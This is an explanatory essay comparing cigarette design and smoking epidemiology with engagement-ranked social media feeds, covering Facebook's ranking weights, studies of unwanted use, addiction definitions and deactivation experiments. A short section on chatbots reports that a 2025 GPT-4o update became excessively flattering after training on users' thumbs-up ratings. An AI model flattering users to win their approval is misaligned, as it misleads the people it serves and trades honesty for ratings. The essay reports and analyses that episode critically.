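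Philip Morris began using ammonia while trying to make a sturdier tobacco sheet, according to *Method for the Determination of Ammonia in Mainstream Cigarette Smoke*. In the early 1960s, while testing the sheet in Marlboro, the company discovered that ammonia also changed the nicotine. Most nicotine in smoke carries an extra proton, which keeps it in the droplets. Ammonia makes smoke less acidic, so more of the nicotine loses that proton and becomes "free-base" nicotine. This form evaporates and crosses cell membranes more easily, so it should reach the brain faster. Marlboro's market share rose suddenly in the 1960s, and its success led rivals to use ammonia too, according to *From Tobacco Cigarettes to Electronic Cigarettes*.

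Scientists still dispute how much the ammonia mattered. *Spectrophotometric determination of ammonia levels in tobacco fillers* describes a study in which people smoked cigarettes with different amounts of ammonia and ended up with the same amount of nicotine in their blood. That study included no cigarettes with very little ammonia, so it could have missed an effect that takes only a small amount. *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered* found that Philip Morris measured ammonia in the smoke of its test cigarettes in the late 1990s but left the results out of the published report. The omission is odd, but the results were mixed, since some additives raised the ammonia and others lowered it.

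The evidence on filters is much clearer. Laboratories used to rate cigarettes with a machine that took puffs of a fixed size at fixed intervals. Manufacturers put tiny holes around the filter that diluted the smoke with air. The machine then recorded less tar and nicotine, so the company could call the cigarette "light". But smokers often cover the holes with their fingers. They also take deeper and more frequent puffs, or smoke more cigarettes, until they get the nicotine they are used to. They inhale more tar as they do so, and *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound* reports no significant health benefit from switching to light cigarettes.

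A Japanese study shows how large this compensation can be. Based on the ratings, men whose brands were rated at 0.1 milligrams of nicotine should have taken in about one-eleventh as much as men whose brands averaged 1.1 milligrams. Their urine contained 53% as much cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine (*Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake*). The men had chosen their own brands, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to see what besides compensation could explain a nearly sixfold gap between the expected and measured amounts.

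Judge Kessler found in 2006 that the companies controlled nicotine levels to create and sustain addiction while publicly denying it, according to a compilation of her findings reposted by Clear The Air, a Hong Kong anti-smoking group. She barred the words "light" and "mild" and ordered the companies to publish statements admitting that they designed cigarettes for the best nicotine delivery (Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*).

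### Facebook's points

The company can change the weights in a feed's ranking formula, which determine how much each predicted like, comment or share adds to a post's score, but a feed has no single ingredient to adjust.

Facebook overhauled its News Feed weights in January 2018. Adam Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the company would predict which posts people might want to interact with and favour those that led to "meaningful interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) made the weights public, using documents that Haugen had leaked. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare with no added text earned five, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least about five different words, according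 to KVIA, a Texas television station. Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

These points measured how well the feed was doing, and Facebook then ordered posts to earn as many as possible. Suppose it has to choose between two posts by friends of the same user, so that the multipliers make no difference. One is a graduation photo and the other claims that dog owners are selfish. All the probabilities are invented:

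| Response | Points | Photo: chance | Photo: score | Dog post: chance | Dog post: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 0.30 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4% | 0.20 | 6% | 0.30 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 4% | 1.20 |
| Total | | | 0.80 | | 1.55 |

The feed ranks the dog post first. The user might well prefer the photo if asked, but the total doesn't include that preference, and an angry comment adds as much to the total as a kind one.

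Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in 2018 that this was happening to real posts. The BuzzFeed list "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. If every comment was long enough to count and no share had added text, those responses carried the same weight in the formula as 545,000 likes. Peretti had a commercial interest in the formula, but Facebook's data scientists agreed that it was having "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

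The weights came from experiments in which Facebook gave some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments, then used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after getting each kind of response. A comment therefore counted as much as 30 likes because of its effect on how many new posts people wrote, and the weights did not measure how much readers valued the argument under a post.

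Facebook had worried through 2017 about falling numbers of comments and original posts, so it had a business motive for the new formula as well as the stated one of improving users' well-being. The formula reduced the time people spent on Facebook, as Mark Zuckerberg had publicly predicted. This suggests the company was not simply maximising hours, although the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. An employee in an internal training video gave a business reason for avoiding too much passive video: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." Cigarette makers had less to fear from harming their customers, because they could count on many of them being unable to quit.

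Facebook later changed parts of the formula. In spring 2020 it stopped giving extra weight to civic and health posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Zuckerberg was willing to test a wider change but, according to an employee's memo, would not launch it if it substantially reduced interactions. By September 2020 emoji reactions earned between zero and two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

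The emoji change alone would not put the graduation photo first. With reactions at zero, the dog post still scores higher, 1.25 to 0.60, because most of its score comes from comments. Facebook would have to cut the value of a comment from 30 points to about eight for the photo to come first.

### What users say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether a real feed favours posts that users would not choose. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, mixed the two sets together, and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see more like it.

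The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. (Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.) Users valued the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18, but across all subjects they valued the ranked tweets slightly more, by 0.06. The common claim that engagement ranking gives people what they don't want therefore holds for politics on Twitter but not for the feed as a whole.

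Asking people what they want has its own problems. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets by stated preference, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because the re-sorting dropped tweets from the other political side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common as in the ranked feed. The researchers also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from.

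Newer studies have found the same gap between engagement and stated values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values their feed should promote, and the resulting order did not correlate with that of their existing engagement feed. A 2026 study of the For You page on X (formerly Twitter) found that the feed drifted further from users' stated values as the algorithm got better at reading their behaviour (Stanford University, 2026). The feed also served more "ragebait" to Democrats, for reasons that are unclear (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*).

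However, stated values are an imperfect measure of what someone wants to look at. A person can sincerely believe that a feed should carry more foreign news and still prefer football coverage. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished what draws engagement from what an ideal feed would show, but some of their answers were about what other people ought to see.

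A field experiment described by Northwestern University (2026) avoids some of these problems by having people use a different feed. Over two months, the researchers compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological one, and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. They analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic posts, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. This suggests that a platform could drop some of what engagement ranking promotes without becoming less enjoyable.

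### How much use is unwanted?

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) tried to measure whether people are unable to stop looking at a feed, which is different from disliking what it shows. Economists call a product addictive if using it today makes people want it more tomorrow and they use it more than they had planned. The paper tested for each property separately.

In 2020, researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and had them install an app that recorded their phone use. They studied the use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

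As a test for habit, a random group was offered $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, for three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. About a fifth of the reduction remained, as one would expect if the apps are habit-forming.

To test self-control, they gave another random group an optional tool for setting daily limits on each app. A person with no difficulty stopping would have had little reason to use it. In this group, 89% set limits, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

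Allcott and colleagues then used these results in an economic model, which estimated that people would use the apps 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no self-control problems. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the 22-minute fall was measured directly. The effect also varied widely between participants. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

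The estimate has several limits, most of which Allcott and colleagues point out. The participants were adults with an average age of 34, and the study took place in the first year of the pandemic, before short videos took over most feeds. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, so an ordinary settings menu would probably have less effect. The apps included web browsers, so some of the 48 minutes were not spent on social media. Adjusting the sample to match the American population made the estimate larger.

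Limits seem to work much less well when someone else chooses them. In four experiments with more than 870 young adults, researchers told some participants to keep their social media use under 30 or 60 minutes a day, and the vast majority of them went over (Dolan, 2026, *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*). They may have tried and failed, or they may not have wanted to cut down much. Allcott's participants had chosen their own limits, and the app enforced them.

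None of this shows that ranking causes the overuse. Allcott and colleagues did not change anyone's feed, and people may overuse Instagram because their friends are there. In the 2020 election study, however, researchers switched some people to a chronological feed, and those people spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. Twitter's internal tests also found that ranking increased the time people spent. Since many people spend longer than they want to, it is reasonable to infer that ranking causes some of the unwanted time, but people may be happy to spend the extra minutes. A trial could test this by giving people different feeds and seeing whether those with the engagement-based feed set themselves stricter limits.

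Smokers compensate for a weaker cigarette by smoking it harder, but Facebook users given the less engaging chronological feed used Facebook less. Some may have gone elsewhere for the same thing. In an experiment by Collis and Eggers, students limited to ten minutes of social media a day spent more time on messaging apps, and their total screen time did not fall. That looks a little like compensation, although one would expect the same of people who just wanted to talk to their friends.

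### The dispute over the word

The main American manual of mental disorders, DSM-5, lists gambling disorder as an addiction, and the World Health Organization's ICD-11 also recognises gaming disorder. Neither lists social media addiction, as *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* notes. Researchers who study it mostly borrow six symptoms from other addictions: the person is preoccupied with the activity, needs more and more of it to get the same pleasure (tolerance), uses it to escape bad moods, feels distress without it (withdrawal), tries and fails to cut down, and suffers at work or in relationships.

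Withdrawal is the easiest of these to test, because researchers can ask people to stop. In *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*, Wadsley and Ihssen (2023) asked 51 students to give up social media, apart from messaging apps, for a week and questioned them several times a day. Most cut their use heavily rather than stopping. Their cravings did not increase, and in a laboratory task they did not work harder for access to the apps. Both unpleasant and pleasant feelings became somewhat weaker. Students with more symptoms of problematic use reacted no differently from the others.

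The study was small, and only 35 students answered often enough to be included in the mood analysis. An earlier study by Stieger and Lewetz found more craving and boredom during a week without social media, and about 60% of its participants lapsed at least once. Even so, most regular smokers become irritable and lose sleep during a week without cigarettes, and an effect that large would be hard to miss in any of these studies.

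The evidence for tolerance is weaker still. Paul Mele could measure tolerance in rats by finding how much more nicotine it took to disrupt their work. For social media, the evidence is usually a person's answer to one question about needing to use the apps more and more. People's use also grows when their friends join or the videos get better, so growing use alone doesn't show tolerance.

The share of social media users who count as addicted depends heavily on the rule researchers use to classify them. *Heterogeneity of Prevalence of Social Media Addiction Across Multiple Classification Schemes* (Cheng, Ebrahimi and Luk, 2022) compares four rules applied to the same answers from British and American adults, who rated six symptoms from one to five. The strictest rule required a rating of at least four on every symptom, and the loosest required at least three on more than half of them. Estimates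 ranged from 1% to 15% in Britain and from 0% to 11% in the United States. The paper favours the loosest rule because it best matched groups that a statistical method had found in the answers, but nobody had examined the participants to see who was ill.

Other surveys fall in the same range. *Socio-Demographic and Attitudinal Correlates of Problematic Social Media Use* summarises a pooled analysis of 62 studies from 32 countries, which found rates of 5% on strict criteria and 13% on looser ones. Facebook's own survey in 2018 found 3.1%. In HBSC, a large survey of adolescent schoolchildren in Europe, central Asia and Canada, problematic use rose from 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2022. By contrast, about two-thirds of American smokers say they want to quit altogether.

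Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American Instagram users and found that 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. They think most heavy use is habit, such as opening the app whenever one sits down, and that news coverage encourages people to call it addiction. In three years of American news, they found 4,383 articles that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit" (Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025)).

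The label may also do harm. When Anderson and Wood prompted a second group of users to think of their Instagram use as an addiction, they felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and Instagram more. Mike Masnick goes further in Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* (2026). A change in how people feel after a prompt is thin support for that claim, since it doesn't show that they went on to use Instagram more or live worse.

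Some researchers avoid the word "addiction" but still treat the problem as serious. In November 2026 one group called for "problematic internet use" to be treated as a global health concern, a category that also covers compulsive shopping, pornography and searching for symptoms of illness (The Irish Times' *Problematic internet use should be treated as a global health concern* (2026)). The group wanted stricter regulation of the features that keep people online, according to Euronews' *‘Problematic internet use’ is a growing health concern, experts warn* (2026). Regulators can act on such features without a diagnosis, though a plaintiff who claims to be addicted may well need one.

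### Objections and replies

A feed contains no drug, which is the most obvious objection to comparing it with a cigarette. But psychiatrists accept that some people are addicted to gambling, which involves no drug either. Slot machines and feeds both offer unpredictable rewards, and companies can refine both by testing small changes on users. These similarities show only that a feed could be addictive, because many activities, such as fishing, offer unpredictable rewards and few people need treatment for them. It is also too easy to score as addicted on the usual questionnaires. When Satchell and colleagues adapted one to ask about seeing friends in person, 69% of people scored as addicted.

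A second difficulty is that feeds differ from user to user. Every Marlboro delivers nicotine, but one teenager's feed may be full of woodworking and another's full of extreme diets, so an average across users may describe neither teenager. Critics rightly answer that everyone gets the same endless scroll and automatic video, but endless scroll would hold nobody if the posts were dull. Because the design and the content work together, an experiment that removed only the scroll might find a small effect.

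People also benefit greatly from social media. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year, while a single large platform gives them benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion. On these figures, social media is more like a good restaurant where people overeat than like a cigarette. But such estimates may overstate the benefits, because they are typically based on how much one person would need to be paid to leave while everyone else stays. Bursztyn and colleagues found that the overall value turned negative once they counted the harm to people who are left out when they don't join. Some users stay because their friends do, even though they would prefer that the platform did not exist.

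A feed is made of speech, and in the United States the First Amendment protects much of what platforms do with it. This is an objection to regulating feeds rather than to calling them addictive, since a novel can be both protected and hard to put down. The objection may also be weakest for the feeds that worry critics most. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of posts as expression when it follows the platform's own content standards, but left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to how users behave. A company that says its software merely gives people what they click on may therefore find it harder to argue that the feed expresses the company's views.

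### Chatbots

Chatbots such as ChatGPT can acquire a similar bias without a feed. Developers train them partly on human approval. People rate answers, software learns to predict the ratings, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. Someone may rate an answer highly because it flatters them, just as a Facebook user may comment on a post because it infuriates them.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. This account is good evidence that training on approval can push a chatbot towards flattery. But the idea that flattery makes people use a chatbot more than they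 want to is only a guess, and thumbs-up ratings can't test it. Researchers could test it with Allcott's method by letting chatbot users set their own limits and comparing a flattering version with a blunter one.

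## How does the evidence of harm compare with the evidence on smoking?

Proof that people scroll more than they want to does not show that scrolling harms them, because a habit can be hard to break and still do little damage. Scientists took about fifteen years to establish that smoking causes lung cancer, using interviews, questionnaires and death certificates. Social media researchers have run large randomised experiments, which the early smoking researchers never had. But the average effects they find are small, and they disagree about what those effects mean for teenagers.

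### How scientists linked smoking to lung cancer

Lung cancer was rare in 1900 but became much more common over the following decades, especially among men in cities. British registries recorded increases of about fifteen-fold. According to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, doctors suspected that better diagnosis or car exhaust explained the rise, but men had also taken up cigarettes over the same period. Two German studies, published in 1939 and 1943, found that most lung cancer patients smoked, but few English-speaking scientists noticed the studies.

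In Britain, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill began with a case-control study, which compares the pasts of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. Interviewers asked patients in London hospitals how much they smoked, and Doll and Hill paired each lung cancer patient with another patient of the same sex and about the same age. Their 1950 results showed that 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about 14 times as high among the cancer patients (647 to 2, against 622 to 27). The difference in the number of non-smokers looks small because nearly every man smoked.

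The interviewers usually knew which patients had cancer, so they might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill could check this because doctors had at first wrongly diagnosed some patients with lung cancer. The interviewers had believed the diagnosis, but those patients reported smoking about as much as the comparison group.

Doll and Hill then asked healthy people about smoking and recorded who died over the following years. In 1951 they sent a questionnaire to 59,600 British doctors, and two-thirds replied (*Tobacco smoking and the risk of Parkinson disease*). By 1956, the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 among men who had never smoked. It was 0.47 among light smokers, 0.86 among moderate smokers and 1.66 among those who smoked about 25 or more cigarettes a day, 24 times the rate for non-smokers. Later results showed lower rates among doctors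 who had quit, and the longer ago they had quit, the lower the rate.

*Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) covers fifty years of deaths among 34,439 of the men. Smokers died more often from 11 of the 13 cancers that an international agency had concluded smoking can cause. Another 13 cancers, for which earlier evidence was thin or inconsistent, accounted for 638 deaths and showed no overall link with smoking. If smokers simply had weaker constitutions or worse habits in general, they should have died more often of those cancers too.

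### Could a hidden cause explain it?

Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, suggested that a gene might make people both fond of smoking and prone to lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out how strong such a hidden cause would have to be. If tobacco were harmless and smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers only because of an imaginary "hormone X", the hormone would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

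To see why, suppose that a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have the hormone, and that it multiplies the risk of cancer by k. The smokers' risk divided by the non-smokers' risk is then:

(1 + (k − 1) × p₁) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × p₀)

However much the hormone multiplies the risk of lung cancer, it cannot make the ratio of smokers' risk to non-smokers' risk greater than the share of smokers who have the hormone divided by the share of non-smokers who have it. If 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers had the hormone, and it multiplied the risk by ten, smokers would have 2.3 times the risk. Even if nobody could get lung cancer without the hormone, the ratio would be only three. A trait that more than one in nine non-smokers have cannot explain a ninefold risk, because more than 100% of smokers would need to have it. Nobody has found a gene or a habit that comes close to explaining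 a ninefold risk.

*The impossible confounder*, a paper about vaccines, gives a looser version of the rule, in which the two links need only multiply to the observed ratio. That version overstates how much hidden causes can explain. A trait that is three times as common among smokers and triples the risk would meet the looser rule for a ninefold ratio, but it could produce a ratio of at most 1.8.

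Cornfield's argument helps much less when the observed effect is small. Suppose that 40% of teenagers who use social media heavily have parents who quarrel, compared with 20% of other teenagers, and that quarrelling parents double the risk of depression. These numbers are invented but unremarkable. The formula gives 1.4 ÷ 1.2, so the heavy users would be 17% more likely to be depressed even if social media had no effect.

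The ratios available to the Surgeon General's committee in 1964 were far larger. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* gives a summary odds ratio of 5.4 for 25 case-control studies, although individual results ranged from 0.8 to 35.4. In seven studies that followed people over time, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers, and the lowest of the seven ratios was 4.9.

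Two studies by the American Tobacco Company had found no extra deaths among tobacco workers, who smoked heavily. The committee dismissed both because the studies compared the workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and did not record which workers smoked. The committee also considered whether the link between smoking and lung cancer was consistent across studies, whether smoking came before the disease, and whether the link fitted what biologists knew. It judged that smoking does far more to cause lung cancer in men than any other factor.

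### Correlations between social media and mood

In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 American and British teenagers. Researchers using such surveys must choose which questions measure well-being, which measure technology use, and what else to control for, and a researcher who wants a particular answer can usually find choices that produce it. Orben and Przybylski ran thousands of combinations of these choices and examined the full range of results. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, and its association with well-being was about as negative as the association between eating potatoes and well-being.

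The potato comparison became famous, but "technology use" in these surveys included television and video games, so the result is weaker evidence about girls on Instagram. Haidt and others have reported larger correlations when they looked only at girls and social media.

The share of variation explained is also a poor measure of danger. Suppose that half of all adults smoke, and that in one year lung cancer kills 1 in 1,000 smokers and 1 in 10,000 non-smokers. Smoking would multiply the risk by ten, yet it would explain less than 0.04% of the variation in who died of lung cancer, a tenth of the figure for technology and well-being. The share is tiny because most smokers, like most non-smokers, survive any given year.

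Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, also find small correlations. In 2022, Jeffrey Hancock and colleagues combined 226 studies and found an overall link between social media use and well-being that was close to zero, because people who used social media more had somewhat more anxiety and depression but also better social connections. In 2024, Luisa Fassi and colleagues pooled 143 studies covering more than a million teenagers and again found small links with anxiety and depression. Only about one in ten of those studies looked at teenagers with diagnosed or suspected mental illness, who might be the most at risk.

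Studies that follow the same children over time can at least show whether social media use or depressive symptoms came first. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) used yearly surveys of 1,195 young people in Melbourne to compare those who used social media for more than two hours a day with those who used it for less than one. A year later, 6.3 more in every 100 of the heavier users had high levels of depressive symptoms than of the lighter users. Among girls aged 12 and 13, the difference was 10.8 in every 100, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 18.9.

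These differences are not trivial, but the young people estimated their own hours, which most people do badly. The researchers could adjust only for background factors the surveys had recorded. A girl who is starting to feel low may also spend more time online months before a questionnaire detects her depression.

Other recent results are weaker. A survey of Australian teenagers shortly before the country's social media ban for under-16s found almost no link between having an account and anxiety or depression, and a weak link between starting younger and these conditions, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Most young Australians intended to continue using social media*. However, having an account is a crude measure because it doesn't distinguish teenagers who look once a week from those who look all day.

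### Paying people to stop

In a deactivation experiment, researchers randomly choose who leaves the platform, so other influences on well-being, such as quarrelling parents, should be about equally common in both groups. Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran one of the best-known experiments of this kind before the 2018 American midterm elections and published it in 2020. They paid people about $100 to leave Facebook for four weeks. The self-reported well-being of those who left improved by 0.09 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread, and about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.

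The 2020 election project with Meta included a far larger experiment, and its results on mood came out in 2025. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults. They offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for just the first week. Afterwards they asked how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks. The effects are easier to judge beside two other figures in the same paper:

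| Comparison | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook | 0.060 better |
| Leaving Instagram | 0.041 better |
| Leaving Instagram, women aged 18 to 24 | 0.111 better |
| Average psychological treatment or programme | 0.27 better |
| Change in young people's emotional state, 2008 to 2022 | 0.37 worse |

Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the effect is like 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

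Giving the comparison group a week off was a clever way to reduce the expectation effects that Meta blamed for Project Mercury's pilot results. Everyone in the experiment knew it was about quitting, and everyone quit for a while. But people who quit for six weeks could still have expected to feel better than people who quit for one.

*Smartphones, Social Media, and Adolescent Health Outcomes* (Lin, 2025) describes a study that used a phone app to follow people through a one-week break from social media. Symptoms of depression fell by about a quarter, far more than in the randomised trials. But the participants had chosen to take the break, and without a comparison group, nobody can say how they would have felt that week if they hadn't taken it.

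The Facebook result in the 2020 experiment is statistically solid, and the benefit came mainly from people over 35. The Instagram result is weaker because it misses the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the 61 outcomes that the researchers tested. They also had not planned to analyze young women separately, so the finding for that group needs replication. It is still worth taking seriously because critics had worried about young women on Instagram before anyone saw the data.

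Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, which relied on three survey questions asked in the weeks after a tense election. The outside academics, rather than Meta, had the final say over the analysis.

Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that people who left Instagram moved all of the saved time to other apps, while people who left Facebook moved about three-quarters of it. The experiment therefore compared using Instagram with using a little more TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat. If those apps affect mood in the same way, the effect of social media as a whole could be larger than 0.041.

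### When a whole group changes at once

Facebook opened to American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005, which created a natural experiment. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared the change in students' health survey answers after Facebook reached their college with the change at colleges that did not yet have it. Mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived.

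This is close to the 0.09 from the 2020 paper, even though whole campuses joined Facebook together and the people in that experiment left it one by one. But Allcott and colleagues point out that Facebook had no news feed when the campuses joined. The result is therefore only weak evidence about recommender systems, although it is evidence that a social network can affect students' mental health.

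Since 10 December 2025, platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The national online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again three months later. *Early days, early insights* (eSafety, 2026) reports that the share with at least one account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Sleep, self-esteem, distress and well-being did not change.

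Most of the children kept using social media, so a lack of improvement would not show that it is harmless. The share using at least one restricted platform, with or without an account, fell only from about 86% to 81%, and the share using social media daily fell from 61% to 58% (eSafety). About half of those who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, used the law's age limit to test whether the law had reduced social media use. Teenagers just under 16 are much like those just over 16, except that the law covers only the younger ones, so a sudden jump in use at 16 would suggest the law was working. The researchers found no clear jump among the 408 teenagers they followed up. But they had planned their sample to detect a gap of 45 percentage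 points in daily use, and could easily have missed a more realistic one. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16, so the law may have had some effect. A twelve-month survey is due in December 2026.

People's opinions of the ban are weaker evidence than measurements of its effects. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI, 2026) reported that most of the Australian parents and children it surveyed saw benefits for children's mental health, although half the children had kept at least some accounts. In eSafety's survey, only 11.5% of children said the law had affected them positively. The surveys differed in their questions and age ranges, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about any study that asks people how social media, or its absence, has affected them.

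### What a small effect amounts to

Doctors usually describe the harm from smoking as a relative risk and psychologists describe the harm from social media in standard deviations, so comparing the two requires a conversion. Suppose that symptoms of depression follow a bell curve and that the 10% of teenagers with the most symptoms count as depressed. The cut-off is then 1.28 standard deviations above the average. If social media moves everyone 0.09 standard deviations towards depression, people who were just below the cut-off cross it. The share who count as depressed rises from 10% to 11.7%, which is the part of a bell curve above 1.19 (1.28 − 0.09) standard deviations.

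The relative risk is therefore 11.7 ÷ 10, or about 1.2. In a large American study that began in 1982, 101.3 in every 100,000 smokers died of lung cancer each year, compared with 8.6 for non-smokers (*The effect of smoking on lung cancer*). That is a relative risk of nearly 12.

The comparison looks different when measured in extra cases. Among a million teenagers, a rise from 10% to 11.7% means 17,000 more with depression. Among a million smokers, the figures from the American study imply about 930 extra deaths from lung cancer a year. Depression is much more common to begin with, so a small proportional increase affects many people. But a case of depression is not equivalent to a death, and the smokers' deaths accumulate each year, along with those from heart disease and other cancers. According to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026), the Happier Lives Institute, a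 research group, accepted that many scholars would call an effect of 0.09 trivial, but argued that it could still mean substantial harm across millions of young users.

Second-hand smoke, with relative risks of 1.2 and 1.3, is a closer match for social media than smoking is, and governments have banned smoking in workplaces based on those figures. But they had more reason to trust the figures, because scientists already knew that inhaling more of the same smoke causes both diseases. Nobody has found an effect as large as smoking's in heavy users of social media, so the small average effect is less convincing.

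The conversion assumes that every teenager changes by the same amount, which is unlikely. If instead a tenth of teenagers got worse by 0.9 standard deviations and the rest were unaffected, the average change would still be 0.09. But 35% of the affected group would then be above the cut-off, and the overall share would rise to 12.5%.

Harm can occur even when the average effect is zero. Suppose that a tenth of teenagers get worse by 0.9 standard deviations, another tenth improve by as much, perhaps because they find friends online whom they could not find at school, and the rest do not change. The share of teenagers who are depressed still rises to 11.7%, the same as if everyone had got slightly worse, because many of those who got worse cross the threshold for depression, while few of those who improved would otherwise have been depressed.

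The large deactivation experiments recruited adults, so they are especially likely to miss harm to a group of vulnerable teenagers. A 13-year-old with an eating disorder might react to Instagram quite differently from a 40-year-old. To show that this harm exists, researchers would have to identify the vulnerable teenagers in advance, for example by age or earlier symptoms, and test them separately. Otherwise, they could explain away any small average effect by assuming that it hides a larger effect in some group.

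### Haidt, Odgers and the experts

Jonathan Haidt, the social psychologist who wrote *The Anxious Generation*, and the researcher Zach Rausch have made the best-known case that social media harms teenagers. In *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026), they separate two questions. The "product safety question" is whether ordinary use is reasonably safe for young people today. The "historical trends question" is whether the spread of social media in the early 2010s was a major cause of the later rise in teenage depression and anxiety. They conclude that ordinary use is not reasonably safe and that social media was a major cause of the rise, but accept that the historical question is harder.

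Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, disputed the historical claim in a 2024 review of *The Anxious Generation* for *Nature*. Odgers argued that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects of social media and found only small or inconsistent ones, or none. Where studies did find a link over time, it often suggested that young people who already had problems used social media more or differently. Odgers also pointed to other possible causes in the United States, including economic hardship, violence and discrimination, and worried that a false explanation would distract people from them.

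Odgers disagrees with Haidt and Rausch partly because they are discussing different harms. Haidt and Rausch call a product unsafe if ordinary use substantially raises the risk of mental illness or regularly exposes young users to serious direct harms, such as sexual extortion and bullying. They cite an internal Instagram survey which found that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. By that definition, Instagram could be unsafe even if it had never made anyone depressed, so Odgers could be right about depression and Haidt and Rausch could still be right that the product is unsafe.

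Much of the argument about depression is over how to read the experiments. Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 of them in 2024 and found that using social media less had an average benefit of about 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haidt and Rausch objected that many of the experiments were too short. They argued that people who quit for a few days may feel worse because they miss the apps, and that experiments lasting two weeks or more showed clearer benefits.

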